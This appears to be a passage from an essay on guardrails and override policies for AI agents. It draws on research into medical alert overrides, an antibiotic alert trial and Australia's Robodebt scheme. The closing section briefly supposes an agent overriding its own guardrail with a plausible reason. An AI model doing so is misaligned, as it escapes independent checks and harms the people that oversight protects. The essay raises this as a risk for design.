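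In *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (2018), Powers, Shiffman and colleagues reviewed research on hard stops. They concluded that hard stops have an important role but need careful assessment for possible harm, and warned that systems designed without user testing are more likely to have unintended consequences. According to TechTarget, doctors in one of the reviewed studies accepted the hard stops well, probably because they rarely saw them.

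Too many alerts may also drive people to avoid the check. Smart infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, have a library of safe doses with soft limits that staff can override and hard limits that they can't. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* found that hospitals with more alerts used the library slightly less. The correlation was weak (−0.24) and doesn't establish that the alerts caused the lower use. The number of attempts to exceed a hard limit was almost unrelated to library use.

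### What override rates do and don't reveal

Doctors override most medication alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found override rates between 46% and 96%. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) report in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020, which is near the top of that range.

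These rates resemble those of developers who approve nearly every prompt from a coding agent, but medical researchers have done more to assess whether people were right to continue. In most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or doctors checked a set of overrides against guidelines and the patient's chart, and judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study.

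Poly and colleagues include one study of outpatient practices that shows why the override rate can mislead. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers did not judge appropriate.

| Subject of the alert | Alerts that doctors overrode | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides, as a share of all alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
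| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but their overrides were usually right for allergy alerts and wrong for kidney alerts. If a hospital made its most frequently overridden alerts stricter, it would block many harmless prescriptions along with the harmful ones, and if it switched them off, it would lose the kidney alerts too. The kidney alerts are a candidate for stricter enforcement, while the allergy alerts mainly need better rules.

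But reviewers don't all apply the same standard. The share of drug-interaction overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across the studies. A doctor's stated reason, such as "will monitor", may satisfy a reviewer even if nobody monitors the patient. AHRQ considers the evidence moderately strong that override rates are high, but weak that many overrides are inappropriate.

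Doctors often override an alert because of something in the patient's history. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but the study's figures imply that they overrode only 37 of 949, or 4%, when the patient had not. Previous use without trouble is a reasonable argument for continuing, although doctors could have overridden some of these alerts out of a habit of renewing old prescriptions.

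Alert systems that use more of the patient's record can show clinicians fewer alerts without becoming stricter. AHRQ describes a comparison of two commercial products on the same patients, in which the more personalised product produced 93% fewer alerts and identified problems more accurately. The potential reduction is large, since 73 pharmacists in nine US pharmacies overrode 93,010 alerts in the last three months of 2024, or about 1,270 each, according to *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts*.

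### From a silent alert to a live one

Henry Ford Health, a hospital group in Detroit, ran an alert in monitor mode before showing it to doctors. Boettcher, Shallal and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*. The alert fires when a doctor signs an antibiotic order for bacterial sinusitis that uses a drug other than the two recommended ones or lasts longer than five days. From April to August 2024, the software recorded these orders silently. In the same months of 2025, it interrupted the doctor and offered the recommended prescription, ready to sign. The doctor could still keep the original order.

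The share of patients who received the recommended drug for five days rose from 7% to 30%. Doctors took a median of seven seconds to respond. The silent alert fired 3,137 times and the live one 3,037 times, so monitoring predicted the number of interruptions to within about 3%. A monitoring log should be reliable for this kind of prediction because the alert reacts to the doctor's first attempt.

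The study had no control group, so something else could have changed between the two years. The researchers tried to check for this by measuring supportive treatment, such as nasal sprays, which the alert did not address. Its use rose only from 66% to 71%, which could be due to chance, so a general improvement in care is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Even with the live alert, 70% of patients did not get the recommended treatment. The study also didn't assess whether patients needed an antibiotic, and Boettcher and colleagues note that most acute sinusitis diagnoses are wrong and don't call for one. The alert could therefore raise compliance with its rule among patients who shouldn't have received an antibiotic. Similarly, a guardrail trial that labels responses by whether they follow the policy won't show that the policy targets the wrong problem.

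### How Robodebt turned averages into debts

Robodebt involved a much more damaging error of this kind. The Australian government used it between 2015 and 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. The scheme averaged income data from the tax office over time, according to Barwon Community Legal Service, and treated the average as what a person had actually earned while receiving benefits.

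In an invented example, someone earns A$2,000 every two weeks for half a year, loses the job, and receives A$500 in benefits every two weeks for the other half. They correctly report no income while on benefits. Their annual earnings are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 every two weeks. If an income of A$1,000 would have ruled out the benefit, averaging produces a debt of A$6,500 that the person doesn't owe.

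The average would have been accurate for someone with a steady wage, so the errors fell mainly on people whose income varied, such as those who moved in and out of work. An overall error rate would have hidden how poorly the method worked for them, just as it would hide the errors of a refund rule that wrongly denies one legitimate kind of request.

By Christmas 2016, the scheme had grown from a limited release to more than 20,000 automated notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal journal. At that rate, a fault that took four weeks to find and fix would have reached about 80,000 people. The government also used outside debt collectors.

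People could appeal a disputed debt to a tribunal, but they had to start the case themselves. Many won, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes numerous tribunal decisions that struck down the use of averaging. The scheme kept using averaging anyway, so a successful appeal protected only the person who brought it.

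The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims above 500,000. The average debt was roughly A$3,500 to A$4,300 per person, depending on which count is used.

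In 2020 the government settled a class action over the scheme and reduced to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). The public inquiry's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, describes the projected savings as unreal and includes the costs of running the scheme, of experts who tried to repair it and of the inquiries into it. Refunds could not reverse the worst consequences. The Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

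### Would a monitoring phase have caught it?

Robodebt's limited release was staged enforcement rather than monitoring, because people received real notices. In a monitoring phase, officials would have calculated the debts without sending notices and compared a sample with payslips. This would almost certainly have exposed the inaccuracy. Even if averaging had been wrong in only 10% of cases, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 100 would have been about 3 in 100,000.

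Without that comparison, monitoring could have made the scheme look better, because the log would have listed every calculated debt as money to recover and the worst errors would have added to the projected savings. Hospitals can make a similar mistake. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found that administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations, while the doctors and nurses who received it wanted it to improve care.

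Monitoring would not have fixed the legal fault. According to APRA's summary, the Royal Commission found that the scheme did not comply with the income calculation provisions of the Social Security Act. Even if most averages had been close to people's real earnings, the method would still have been wrong under the Act. The government needed a different rule, and should have found that out through a legal review before any trial.

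A slower rollout could still have limited the number of victims, but only if someone had acted on the early results. The Prime Minister's statement accuses earlier ministers of ignoring warnings from victims, public servants and legal experts for almost five years. That accusation comes from a rival party, but the tribunal decisions support the claim that there were warnings. More monitoring data might have been ignored too, unless officials had agreed beforehand what would stop the scheme.

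### What carries over to agents

The warfarin trial's main lesson for agents is that a stricter guardrail prevents harm by denying more actions, including some that people need. Before the company with the customer-service agent removes or restricts overrides, it should therefore find out how long a wrongly denied customer waits for someone who can approve the refund, and set a limit on that wait. A three-day wait may be tolerable for a $20 refund but not for one the customer needs to pay rent.

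Appeals should also be able to change the rule. Suppose an employee approves by hand each overcharge refund that the $500 limit blocks. If nobody reports the pattern, the employee solves the same problem every day while other customers give up. In the running example, false denials ruin about 20 tasks a day. If one in ten of those customers complains, the company sees only two complaints a day. The company could require the policy's owner to review any rule that staff override three times for the same reason, and to look for earlier customers with the same problem.

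Reviewers who label denied refunds during monitoring should check whether the shop owed the money, just as officials could have checked averaged incomes against payslips.

The evidence on overrides applies less well to AI guardrails. A doctor who overrides an alert has professional training, is responsible for the decision and may know the patient. An agent that could override its own guardrail would have no independent check, even if it gave a plausible reason. Override rates are more relevant to employees who review an agent's denied actions, because they can tire of alerts as doctors do.
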